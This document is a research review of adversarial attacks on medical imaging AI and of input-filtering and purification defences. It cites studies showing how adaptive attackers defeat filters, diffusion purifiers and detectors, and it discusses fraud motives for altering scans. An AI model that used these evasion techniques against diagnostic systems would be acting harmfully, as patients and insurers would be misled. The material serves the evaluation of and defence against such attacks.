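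Large lettering would also survive any filter that leaves small lesions visible. Tiny or faint lettering might not, but Clusmann and colleagues did not test filters. Surgical screens routinely display information from the equipment, so rejecting every image that contains text would be awkward. This routine use of text also made Zhang and colleagues' disguise plausible.

A radiologist's reading gives some protection against noise. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the AI's answer doesn't match the image, which looks unchanged. The same applies to hidden text if the radiologist looks at the scan and not just the model's report. A false tumour can't be caught this way, because the image and the AI's answer agree. A filter against noise therefore adds least when a radiologist already reads every image carefully. It is most useful when no radiologist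 checks the software's answer, or when the case is too borderline for an expert to say the answer is wrong.

### Who would do it, and what they would need to know

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue that the most likely attackers already work in healthcare. American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to the diagnoses and procedures they record, and some providers exaggerate these to earn more. One estimate put the cost of medical fraud in the United States as high as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, which would give dishonest doctors a reason to fool it.

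A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If the insurer had required software to confirm from a photograph that surgery was needed, such a doctor could have added noise to photographs of borderline cases to get surgery approved, and a human reviewer would struggle to prove the software wrong. An insurer might want to make mild eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company might want tumours in a trial to measure smaller.

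Submitting another patient's diseased image would be simpler than adding adversarial noise, but Finlayson and colleagues think it would be easier to catch. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a submitted image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. Adding noise to the patient's own image preserves its identifying features.

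Part of the forecast has come true. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in which Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, uses AI in coverage decisions. But its example is a refused steroid injection for back pain, not a diagnosis from a scan.

Because the software belongs to the insurer, the dermatologist would need a transfer attack, which is designed on a substitute model. Finlayson and colleagues tried one that changed each pixel by at most about five brightness levels, and it cut the accuracy of their chest X-ray classifier from 94.9% to 15.1%. However, the substitute had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know.

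Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much such knowledge matters. They varied the architecture, the training images and whether the models were first trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Many developers start with ImageNet because they have few medical images. The table shows the target models' AUROC in one experiment, where the targets had small training sets and the attacker's substitute was trained on different medical images. In each row, either both models were first trained on ImageNet or neither was.

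| Field and starting point | No attack | Substitute with the same architecture | Substitute with a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Eye disease, from scratch | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Radiology, ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Radiology, from scratch | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Pathology, ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Pathology, from scratch | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

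The attack severely reduced the performance of the eye-disease model pretrained on ImageNet and modestly reduced that of the other two pretrained models. It had little effect on the models trained from scratch. This protection is of little use for eye disease, because the model trained from scratch performed poorly even without an attack. In pathology, training from scratch did not reduce performance without an attack. The protection also weakens as training sets grow. With larger sets, Bortsova and colleagues' attacks lowered the performance of models trained from scratch by up to 35%.

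They recommend that developers of security-critical systems not rely only on standard pre-trained components and public datasets, and not disclose design details. A company that builds on a downloadable pathology foundation model goes against this advice. Noise designed on public models can also work against large commercial ones. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's tests, it succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5 and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

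Bortsova and colleagues also consider noise a more likely attack than false tumours, because realistic changes to an image's content are hard to make. That was a fair judgement in 2020, but the 2026 X-ray study makes it much less convincing. Noise still has the advantage of leaving no visible lesion for a second test to disprove.

### Whether anyone has done it

Someone who has broken into a hospital's systems has easier ways to do harm than subtly altering a scan. They can lock the records and demand a ransom, delete scans or change a written report, all without any knowledge of neural networks. Recorded attacks are consistent with this. *UK Healthcare Sector Records Tenfold Increase in Cyber-Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company SonicWall counted 264,000 events in the first five months of 2026. Most exploited known software flaws or ways around a login. Such data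 would not show a subtly altered scan, though, so they are better evidence of what attackers usually do than of whether anyone has altered an image.

The objection is weaker for the insider that Finlayson and colleagues describe. A doctor who sends photographs to an insurer's software has legitimate access to the images but can't edit the software's answer, so altering the image may be the only option. The objection is also weaker for false tumours, because another radiologist who looked at the scan would see that it didn't match a forged report. Even so, a dishonest doctor has no need to attack an algorithm until an insurer makes payment depend on one.

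There is no publicly confirmed case of these attacks being used against a diagnostic AI system in real care. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a threat briefing from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), relies on Mirsky and colleagues' demonstration and names no real incident. An anonymous post, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims that an attacker added faint noise to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at an unnamed English hospital trust, in an incident confirmed in May 2026. Neither the National Health Service (NHS) nor the British device regulator appears to have confirmed it, and there seems to be no press coverage. The account also seems inconsistent, because it describes noise designed to produce confident negative results, yet the AI system's maker supposedly noticed the attack because too many scores fell in the middle of the range.

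The lack of confirmed cases suggests that visible, large-scale sabotage has not occurred, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on single patients. A cancer missed because of added noise would look like an ordinary software error unless someone kept the original image and compared the two. The number of possible targets is also growing. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), half of England's NHS trusts already use AI tools to read X-rays, and all of them are due to have them by 2029. The department presents the tools as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, so an attacker relying on noise would still need the radiologist to miss the disease too.

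## Filtering the image before the model reads it

Input-preprocessing defences are attractive mainly because a maker can put a filter in front of a finished model without retraining the model. Some filters simply smooth the image, while others use a large generative model to redraw all of it. Many work well against attackers who don't know the filter is there, but much less well against attackers who do.

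### Smoothing, compressing and rounding

Gaussian smoothing is an averaging filter that gives the nearest pixels the most weight. A median filter, also known as spatial smoothing, sorts the values in a small window and keeps the middle one. If eight of nine pixels lie between 100 and 103 and an attacker has raised the ninth to 180, the plain average is 110 but the median is 102. The median filter therefore removes isolated outliers better than averaging does.

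JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checks. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result. The finest patterns usually get the largest divisors, so weak ones round to zero and disappear. Adversarial noise often consists of these weak, fine patterns, according to *CASCADENCE*, a paper on layered defences. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) credits Dziugaite and colleagues with showing that JPEG weakens attacks, even at a fairly high quality setting of 75 out of 100.

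Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it as a comparison method, going from 8 bits to 3. Three bits allow only 8 levels, about 36 apart if evenly spaced. Rounding erases most small changes but greatly enlarges the few that cross a rounding boundary. For example, a pixel at 100 becomes 109, and so does one that an attacker has raised from 100 to 102. But a pixel at 90 becomes 73, and if the attacker raises it to 92, it becomes 109.

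Total variation minimisation searches for a new image $z$ that stays close to the original $x$ but changes as little as possible from one pixel to the next:

$$\min_z \; \|z-x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} |z_i - z_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image. A common version first discards a random share of the pixels and reconstructs them from the rest, so the attacker can't predict which changes will survive. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* reports that Guo and colleagues found this method and bit-depth reduction surprisingly effective against three standard attacks, particularly when they also trained the network on filtered images. A maker who trained on filtered images would be changing the model as well as its input.

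### Regenerating the image

Purification uses a generative model to replace the image with a cleaner version of itself. The best-known method, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. The first step mixes the incoming image $x$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

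The closer $\alpha$ is to zero, the more noise the mixture contains. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's faint pattern while leaving the larger structures recognisable. In the second step, the diffusion model gradually removes the noise until a clean-looking image remains. Because the noise is random, the same scan gives a slightly different image on each run.

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the image's content. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measured this for DiffPure on everyday photographs. Raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack from 40.63% to 48.24% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 73.96% to 72.85%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 41.67% under attack and 61.71% on clean images.

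### Results on medical images

The most direct comparison of simple filters is *HERMES*, a student report by Fasulo, Babboni and Omelchenko at the University of Bologna. They trained a classifier to detect the spread of cancer in PatchCamelyon, a public set of small lymph node images, and attacked it with projected gradient descent. The attacker had no knowledge of the filter. The table shows the AUROC scores.

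| Filter | No attack | Changes of up to 2.5 levels | Changes of up to 25 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.001 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.925 | 0.732 | 0.002 |
| Median filter | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.221 |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.505 |

Against the weaker attack, JPEG did as well as total variation minimisation and reduced accuracy on clean images far less. Against the stronger one, only total variation minimisation reached 0.505, which Fasulo and colleagues call "non-trivial" but which is about the same as a coin toss. The filters often seemed to do better as the one-step fast gradient sign method grew stronger, because its coarse noise became easier to remove. A device maker who tested with that attack alone could have chosen an ineffective filter.

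Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar (2023) tried purification on 1,000 images from the same dataset in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, a university project at Harvard. They allowed changes of up to two brightness levels.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 6% |
| Added noise, without denoising | 66% | 58% |
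| Adversarial training | 70% | 57% |
| Diffusion purification | close to 87% | 75% |

Purification had the best results in both columns, although it visibly removed some tissue detail. The comparison with adversarial training is not quite fair because that row uses a different network, the only one of seven that the researchers managed to train adversarially. Ankile and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive but don't explain how they calculated gradients through the purifier's 40 denoising steps, which is the hardest part of such an attack.

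More recent medical studies also report gains. *purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* (2026), in *Neurocomputing*, presents its purifier, AdvPurify-GAN, as the first used for medical images, though the Harvard project came earlier. It reports favourable results under "standard attacks", which is a weaker claim than resisting an attacker who knows about the purifier. Another approach denoises the features that software extracts from the image instead of the image itself. According to Papernotes' *Diffusion-Based Feature Denoising and Using NNMF for Robust Brain Tumor Classification*, a summary of a 2026 paper, this raised a brain tumour classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.47% to 59.5%, with 85.1% accuracy on clean images.

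### A filter with a guarantee

All of these scores come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing is a variant with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change to the image shorter than the certified radius:

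$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives the top answer for a noisy copy. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts $p$ into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

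Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.9. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and 90% of the cloud lies on the "tumour" side of the model's boundary. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. If 90% of a normal distribution lies on one side of the boundary, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from it, which here is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. If the attacker moves the image less than that, the model still classifies more than half of the copies correctly, so the certified radius is about 0.32.

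The noise pattern that defeated the pathology models could change each value by up to 20 brightness levels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 20 levels produces a change of length (20/255) × √150,528, or about 30. That is about 95 times the certified radius of 0.32. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by about a fifth of a level. An attacker who changed values by 20 levels could alter only 16 of them, or about five pixels, and stay within the certified radius.

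Running more copies doesn't close the gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the radius at $\sigma$ = 0.25 would be only about 0.95, at 99.9% confidence. Adding more noise isn't practical either, because certifying a length of 30 at $p$ = 0.9 would require a $\sigma$ almost 24 times the full brightness range, which would leave no tissue visible. Hidden text also falls outside the guarantee, since a change of 20 levels to 1,000 colour pixels already has a length of 4.3.

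The guarantee is that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model confidently misses a tumour in the original image, smoothing can certify that wrong answer. Certification is also slow because it takes thousands of noisy samples per image, as Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) note in *DiffBreak*. With 1,000 noisy copies of each patch, a slide of 10,000 patches would need 10 million runs of the model.

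Some medical systems use the same idea. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes MedRDF, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and attaches a confidence score, without retraining the diagnostic model. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised smoothing with adversarial training in a vision-language model that answers questions about eight types of medical image. Its guarantee also covers only changes below a certain length.

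### Five medical defences against an informed attacker

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) is the central study of medical defences. The researchers rebuilt five published defences, repeated the original attacks on them and got results similar to the published ones. They then designed new attacks tailored to each defence, keeping the changes within the original papers' limits. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks.

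| Defence | Images | No attack | Attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM detector | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
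| GMM detector | Retinal scan | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The MGM detector learns what a network's last hidden layer normally produces for clean images and flags anything unusual. Levy and colleagues included the detector in their attack's objective, so the altered image had to fool both the network and the detector. The detector's exact formula made the calculation unstable, so they replaced it with the distance from the centre of the normal range. Images that fooled this simplified detector also fooled the real one.

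The GMM defence has a separate normal range for each diagnosis and a network trained on attacked images. The researchers attacked it by first pushing the image towards the easiest wrong diagnosis, then raising both the network's and the detector's confidence in that diagnosis. The ensemble averages the answers of several networks. The researchers defeated it by calculating a simple one-step attack for each network and averaging the results. The RBF defence adds layers to the network that make gradients harder to use. The researchers got past it by using many small steps and choosing from several attack methods for each image.

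Only the denoiser resembles a filter. It is part of the diagnostic network and is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Its designers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues did not use the target's parameters. They trained several of their own models with the same defence, designed an attack on those models and used it against the target. The 3% in the table may overstate the attack's strength, because they tested the adversarial images that had proved most effective.

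Levy and colleagues conclude that current defences for medical imaging provide no security. That is somewhat broader than their five examples support. The team had to rebuild two of the defences with different networks because the originals performed poorly, and none of the five was a standalone filter such as JPEG. Still, a diagnostic model that is right on fewer than one image in four is unusable. Levy and colleagues recommend securing the hospital network and using digital signatures to show that nobody has altered a scan. They also want researchers to attack their own defences before publishing them.

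The failure of the detectors is a problem for a newer idea, cleaning only suspicious images. *MedFedPure* (2025) uses an autoencoder to flag altered scans and sends only those to a diffusion purifier. This would leave most patients' images unchanged, which is an advantage for a validated device, but an attacker who can fool the detector also avoids the purifier. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical vision-language models, tests a defence that adds slight noise and acts when features are unusually stable. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's check looks for the opposite, predictions that shift more than usual. Each may suit different models and attacks, but an attacker who knows which check is used could design images to produce the response it treats as normal.

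### Why knowing about the filter helps

An attacker who doesn't know about the filter maximises the loss of the model alone. In the real product, though, the image passes through a filter $T$ first. An informed attacker therefore maximises the loss of the whole chain:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The filter becomes one more layer of the network, and the attacker can calculate the gradient through it too. For example, a filter that averages each pixel in a row with its two neighbours shrinks alternating changes of +2 and −2 to a third of their size. But if the attacker makes ten pixels in a row brighter by 2 and the next ten darker by 2, the eight inner pixels of each group keep the full change. The filter restricts which patterns can exploit the model's weakness without removing the weakness, and the attacker can use the gradient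 to find patterns that get through. A stronger filter would block more of these patterns, but it would also remove more of the image.

When a filter rounds values, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output exactly the same. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction. A simple way around this, known as BPDA, is to apply the real filter when calculating the model's answer but pretend the filter did nothing when calculating the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works well for smoothing and JPEG because their output stays close to the original image. Attackers can also replace the rounding in JPEG with a smooth approximation, a method that *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* credits to Shin and Song.

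In a recent test outside medicine, two image filters protected models much less when the attacker knew about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on models that view pages as images on behalf of users. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are rough, but both drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

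In pathology, Wang and colleagues redesigned a noise pattern to get past a smoothing filter. They used only one foundation model to design it, but it worked on all seven foundation models, so the attacker needed to know the filter but not the model behind it.

A maker could try to keep the filter secret. This would make an attack harder, but Levy and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy the product and extract its model. An attacker could also guess the filter, since only a few are common, or design one change to survive several of them by averaging the gradients.

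### Purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than simple filters. They change even clean images considerably, so an attacker who treats the filter as if it did nothing gets a poor gradient. Computing the exact gradient requires working back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Researchers therefore tested purifiers with approximate gradients for some years, and the purifiers scored well.

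In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solved the memory problem by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating the rest when needed. The attack then takes about twice as long. They tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of everyday subjects, with changes of up to eight brightness levels. The table compares their results with the figure from the original DiffPure evaluation.

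| How the attacker calculated the gradient | DiffPure's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Pretending the purifier did nothing (BPDA) | 86.08% |
| Approximation in the original DiffPure evaluation | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purifiers | 61.57% |
| Exact gradients | 42.75% |

Every row uses the same type of purifier, so most of the difference comes from the quality of the attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, an attack using exact gradients with a limit of four levels cut accuracy to 22%. The original evaluation had reported 40.93% for the same kind of classifier. With a different type of purifier, accuracy fell from 49.8% under the approximate attack to 6.08% under the exact one.

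Kassis and colleagues found further errors in earlier tests and questioned how researchers decide that an attack has succeeded. Because purification is random, an altered image may fail on one run and fool the model on the next. If the attacker needed only one success in ten runs, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 17.19%. If the system purified each image ten times and took a majority vote, accuracy was 39.45%. The majority vote is the fairer test for a hospital willing to purify each image ten times, but the first figure is closer to the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image until it fools the model.

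Another attack used smooth, broad changes and limited how different the whole image looked, according to a standard measure of visual similarity, rather than how much each pixel changed. The purifier's random noise does little to hide such changes. Even with majority voting, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.13% on every classifier tested. *TARO* (2026) ran the same attack on a version of DiffPure and also measured 0.0%. However, the similarity measure was calibrated on everyday images, so a radiologist might notice changes that it treats as invisible.

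Purifiers are meant to remove an attack by pulling any image back towards normal ones. Kassis and colleagues argue that this fails because the denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker with correct gradients can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had tested purifiers against attackers who knew the random noise in advance. It found that the purifiers' resistance came mainly from randomness and that they had little ability to remove the attack itself.

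### What a fair test includes

These failures suggest that a maker or regulator should check that the attacker in a filter's robustness test knows the filter and uses gradients through the entire chain, from the incoming image to the final answer. If the filter blocks the gradient, the tester needs a substitute for it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its defence does much better because some of its software operations stop gradients from reaching the attacker. A real attacker could rewrite those operations, so the improvement is weak evidence of robustness.

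For a defence that uses randomness, the attacker should average the gradient over many runs, and the tester should evaluate each altered image many times. Du and colleagues repeated one attack on the same 60 images and got accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they purified each image once. With 50 purifications per image, the range narrowed to 55–58.33%. *ADBM* (2024) found that some earlier tests with full gradients had still used too few attack steps or random samples.

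A test should also cover more than small pixel changes. *NAPPure* (2025) found that standard purifiers are much less effective when the attacker blurs or warps the image or covers part of it. The results should include accuracy on clean images, measured with the same filter settings and voting rule, because a filter can score well under attack at the expense of accuracy on those images.

Testing a purifier by attacking it takes a lot of computing power. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end graphics processors for two days to attack one on just 64 photographs. A medical device maker would have to run such a test on far larger images, and repeat it after changing the filter.

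Several newer purifiers have better reported results. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and keeps 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with 84.6% on clean images, but that test used the BPDA approximation. *TARO* reports that its purifier stays substantially more robust than DiffPure under the low-frequency attack. The best version in *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reaches 36.87% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, so the model still gets most of them wrong.

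The MimicDiffusion results are a reason to wait for outside tests before trusting a purifier. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the original only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had left out the gradient that runs through the guidance. With the correct gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote, and to 2.73% if a single wrong answer in 128 runs counted as a failure.

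Neither Kassis and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested medical images, where the numbers could differ. Du and colleagues found that a purifier's protection depends heavily on the images used to train it. For the same CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under attack was 37.89% with a purifier trained on a broad mix of similar photographs and 7.65% with one trained on pictures of food. The gap was much smaller on clean images, where accuracy was 90.43% and 82.75%. A hospital whose scanner or stain produces images unlike those used to train the purifier could therefore lose much of the protection without a comparable drop in everyday accuracy.

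## What filtering does to signs of disease

Even a filter that stopped every attack would change the images of patients whom nobody is attacking. This could matter in mammograms, where tiny calcium deposits called calcifications can be an early sign of cancer. Suppose a mammogram has pixels 0.1 mm wide and shows a calcification 0.2 mm across that fills a block of 2 by 2 pixels. The calcification has a brightness of 180, and the surrounding tissue has a brightness of 100. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the window centred on it. No window contains more than four bright pixels, so at least five of the nine values are 100. The middle value is therefore always 100, and the filter erases the calcification.

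Plain averaging would leave a blur four pixels wide, with its brightest pixels at about 136, which is 36 levels above the tissue instead of 80. A calcification 0.3 mm across would remain after median filtering but lose its four corners, changing from a square to a plus sign. Real tissue is less uniform than in this example, so even the smaller deposit might leave a faint mark. The filter does more damage if the software shrinks the image first. If the software halves the width and height, each pixel covers 0.2 mm and the same filter can erase deposits up to 0.4 mm across.

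Changes of shape matter because radiologists use the shape of calcifications to judge how suspicious they are. *CAR Practice Guidelines on Breast Imaging and Interventions* (Fleming, Crivellaro and colleagues, 2026), written for the Canadian Association of Radiologists (CAR), describes a similar problem with synthetic mammograms, which are flat images that software computes from a stack of thin slices through the breast. Synthetic mammograms can make some calcifications look less suspicious than they are. The guidelines therefore strongly recommend magnified conventional views of any new or unclear calcification, and forbid reading a synthetic image without the slices.

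### Processing cannot add information

A theorem called the data processing inequality gives the general limit. Let $D$ be the patient's true diagnosis, $X$ the image and $T(X)$ the filtered image. Then

$$I(D;\,T(X)) \le I(D;\,X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the diagnosis. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the original image can run the filter on it, so the original is always at least as informative as the filtered copy. This is true even of a denoiser trained on millions of scans. Training gives the denoiser knowledge of what scans usually look like, but no further knowledge of this patient.

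The two sides are equal when the filter removes only detail that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The calcification example is the opposite extreme. On uniform tissue, filtering makes the mammogram of a woman with the deposit identical to that of a woman without it, so no model can tell them apart.

*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the theorem to an "ideal observer", a hypothetical reader that makes the best possible use of an image. Denoising can never improve this reader's performance, but it can improve a real model's, because a real model uses the information imperfectly and a cleaner image may be easier for it to interpret.

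Defensive filters rely on this gap. Adversarial noise usually leaves a tumour visible to a radiologist, so the information is still in the image even when the model's output is wrong. A filter that restores the correct output makes that information easier for the model to use. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful filter, but the benefit depends on the model, so the manufacturer has to measure it.

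### Detecting lesions after denoising

Developers often judge a denoiser by how closely its output resembles a clean reference image. Most such scores average over the whole image, so losing a four-pixel calcification from a mammogram of ten million pixels barely changes them. A more relevant test is whether a reader can still find the lesion.

Li and colleagues ran this test on simulated nuclear medicine images. Half of the images had a faint spot at a known position on a lumpy background, and several algorithms were used to detect it. One that used only weighted sums of the pixels had an AUROC of 0.6376 on the noisy images. Denoising with a three-layer network left that score unchanged, but a seven-layer network lowered it to 0.6316 and a 15-layer network to 0.6158. Each score had a standard error of 0.003, so the drop from 0.6376 to 0.6158 is unlikely to be chance.

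Those denoisers were deliberately simple, but the researchers also tested two more realistic kinds, with up to 13 layers. These raised a standard similarity score, on which 1 means identical to the clean image, from 0.37 to about 0.95. In the main comparison, however, all five mathematical readers did worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones. As the denoisers became deeper, performance fell most for small spots, with no statistically significant loss for the largest. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that counts every pixel equally, which gives large spots more weight than small ones.

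The study also found that denoising helped a diagnostic network with only three layers, which detected the spot better after a three-layer denoiser had cleaned the image. The benefit disappeared when either network was made deeper. Commercial diagnostic models are much deeper, which suggests they would gain little, but they also face harder tasks than finding a spot in a known place.

Total variation minimisation, one of the defensive filters, can have the same problem. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) added a term to the filter's objective that rewards it for preserving the signal a reader needs. As this term was given more weight, detection improved towards its level on the original noisy images. A manufacturer could tune a defensive filter this way, but only for the signs of disease it thought to include.

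In the most recent of these studies, *One Step Is Optimal*, Sereda and Jha (2026) inserted artificial lesions into real low-dose abdominal CT scans and measured how well a mathematical reader detected them before and after denoising. They trained three types of network in three ways, repeating each combination three times, for 27 runs. The lesions were 40, 80 or 160 Hounsfield units (HU, the CT scale of density) brighter than the surrounding tissue. They scored detection with $d'$, the number of standard deviations between the reader's average ratings for images with and without a lesion.

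At 160 HU, the denoised images resembled full-dose scans more closely than the originals did, but detectability fell in all 27 runs, by roughly 7–8% on average. At 40 and 80 HU, the average changes in detectability ranged from a 0.7% loss to a 2.4% gain.

The 8% fall in $d'$ at 160 HU matters less than it seems. The reader started with a $d'$ of 6.06, and if its ratings follow a normal distribution, its AUROC was above 0.9999 both before and after the fall. At 40 HU, where the reader made more mistakes, the networks trained on full-dose scans raised $d'$ from 1.51 to about 1.55, which corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.857 to 0.863. The experiment is good evidence that similarity scores can mislead, but weak evidence that denoising hides lesions of the size tested, about eight pixels across. It did not test anything as small as the calcification.

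### Detail that the scanner never recorded

A diffusion purifier can also add false detail, because it mixes noise into the image and then generates a clean version. Suppose the 2 by 2 calcification is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the purifier uses $\alpha = 0.9$. Mixing lowers the contrast to 0.19 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to each pixel. The best possible reader, told exactly where to look on uniform tissue, would add up the four pixels and reach an AUROC of only 0.80. By the data processing inequality, no denoiser applied to the noisy image can raise that limit.

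The purifier has to produce a clean image even where noise has hidden the evidence, so it fills in what was common in its training images. It could draw normal tissue over a real deposit, or a deposit on normal tissue, and neither error would look uncertain. Mirsky and colleagues' CT attack deliberately used the same ability to add and remove tumours.

Sereda and Jha looked for false lesions by comparing the reader's ratings of lesion-free patches before and after denoising. The measure was 0.028 before denoising and between 0.022 and 0.033 afterwards, so there was no clear increase. However, these networks learned to predict the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, which tends to blur uncertain detail. A diffusion purifier instead generates one sharp image from those possibilities, so the result is only weak evidence that purifiers don't invent lesions. A maker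 would need to test a purifier on healthy patients as well as diseased ones, because invented lesions would lower specificity.

### Detecting lesions after compression

JPEG compression is a defensive filter, but hospitals also compress images to save storage and speed up transmission, so radiologists have studied the effects for years. Lossless compression lets software restore every pixel exactly and typically shrinks a file to between a half and a third of its size. Lossy compression discards some of the image and can shrink the file much further. Only lossy compression can weaken an attack, because lossless compression preserves the attacker's noise.

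Radiologists seem to tolerate a good deal of lossy compression. Radiology Business' *Lossless and Lossy* describes a test in which five experienced radiologists looked for calcifications and masses on 112 original and compressed mammograms. Compression to one-eightieth of the original size had no effect on their detection rate. This is direct evidence against the fear that any loss of image data endangers patients, but the test was too small to rule out a slight drop in detection. Even if none of 112 readings had changed, the true rate of changed readings could have been as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

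The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) makes the same point about small studies. It also warns that compression may do no measurable harm across a mix of easy and hard cases, yet make an inexperienced reader more likely to miss a difficult finding. Compression sometimes helps readers by smoothing out noise, and in that case the paper suggests that hospitals apply the smoothing routinely, as a separate step.

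Compression may affect software differently from a radiologist. The European Society of Radiology cites preliminary signs that it could significantly affect computer-aided detection, the older name for software that marks possible lesions. The SSK, Germany's radiation protection commission, however, describes studies in which software measured lung nodules on CT just as well after compression to one forty-eighth of the original size. It calls those results controversial and recommends less compression. Both documents predate most of today's neural networks, so neither can replace testing the product.

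### Rules on lossy compression

The United States has specific rules for mammograms. The FDA amended its mammography regulations in a final rule (Federal Register, 2023). According to the FDA, a facility must keep original mammograms in the format in which it produced them, and if it transfers a digital mammogram for final interpretation, it must be able to supply the original digital images. Under FDA guidance, facilities should keep digital mammograms uncompressed, losslessly compressed, or as printed copies good enough for final interpretation (Imaging Technology News, 2017). The American College of Radiology tells facilities that the FDA requires lossless images for both final interpretation and storage. For other kinds of image, the FDA asks only for the name of the compression method and the ratio, according to *Implementing Lossy Compression*.

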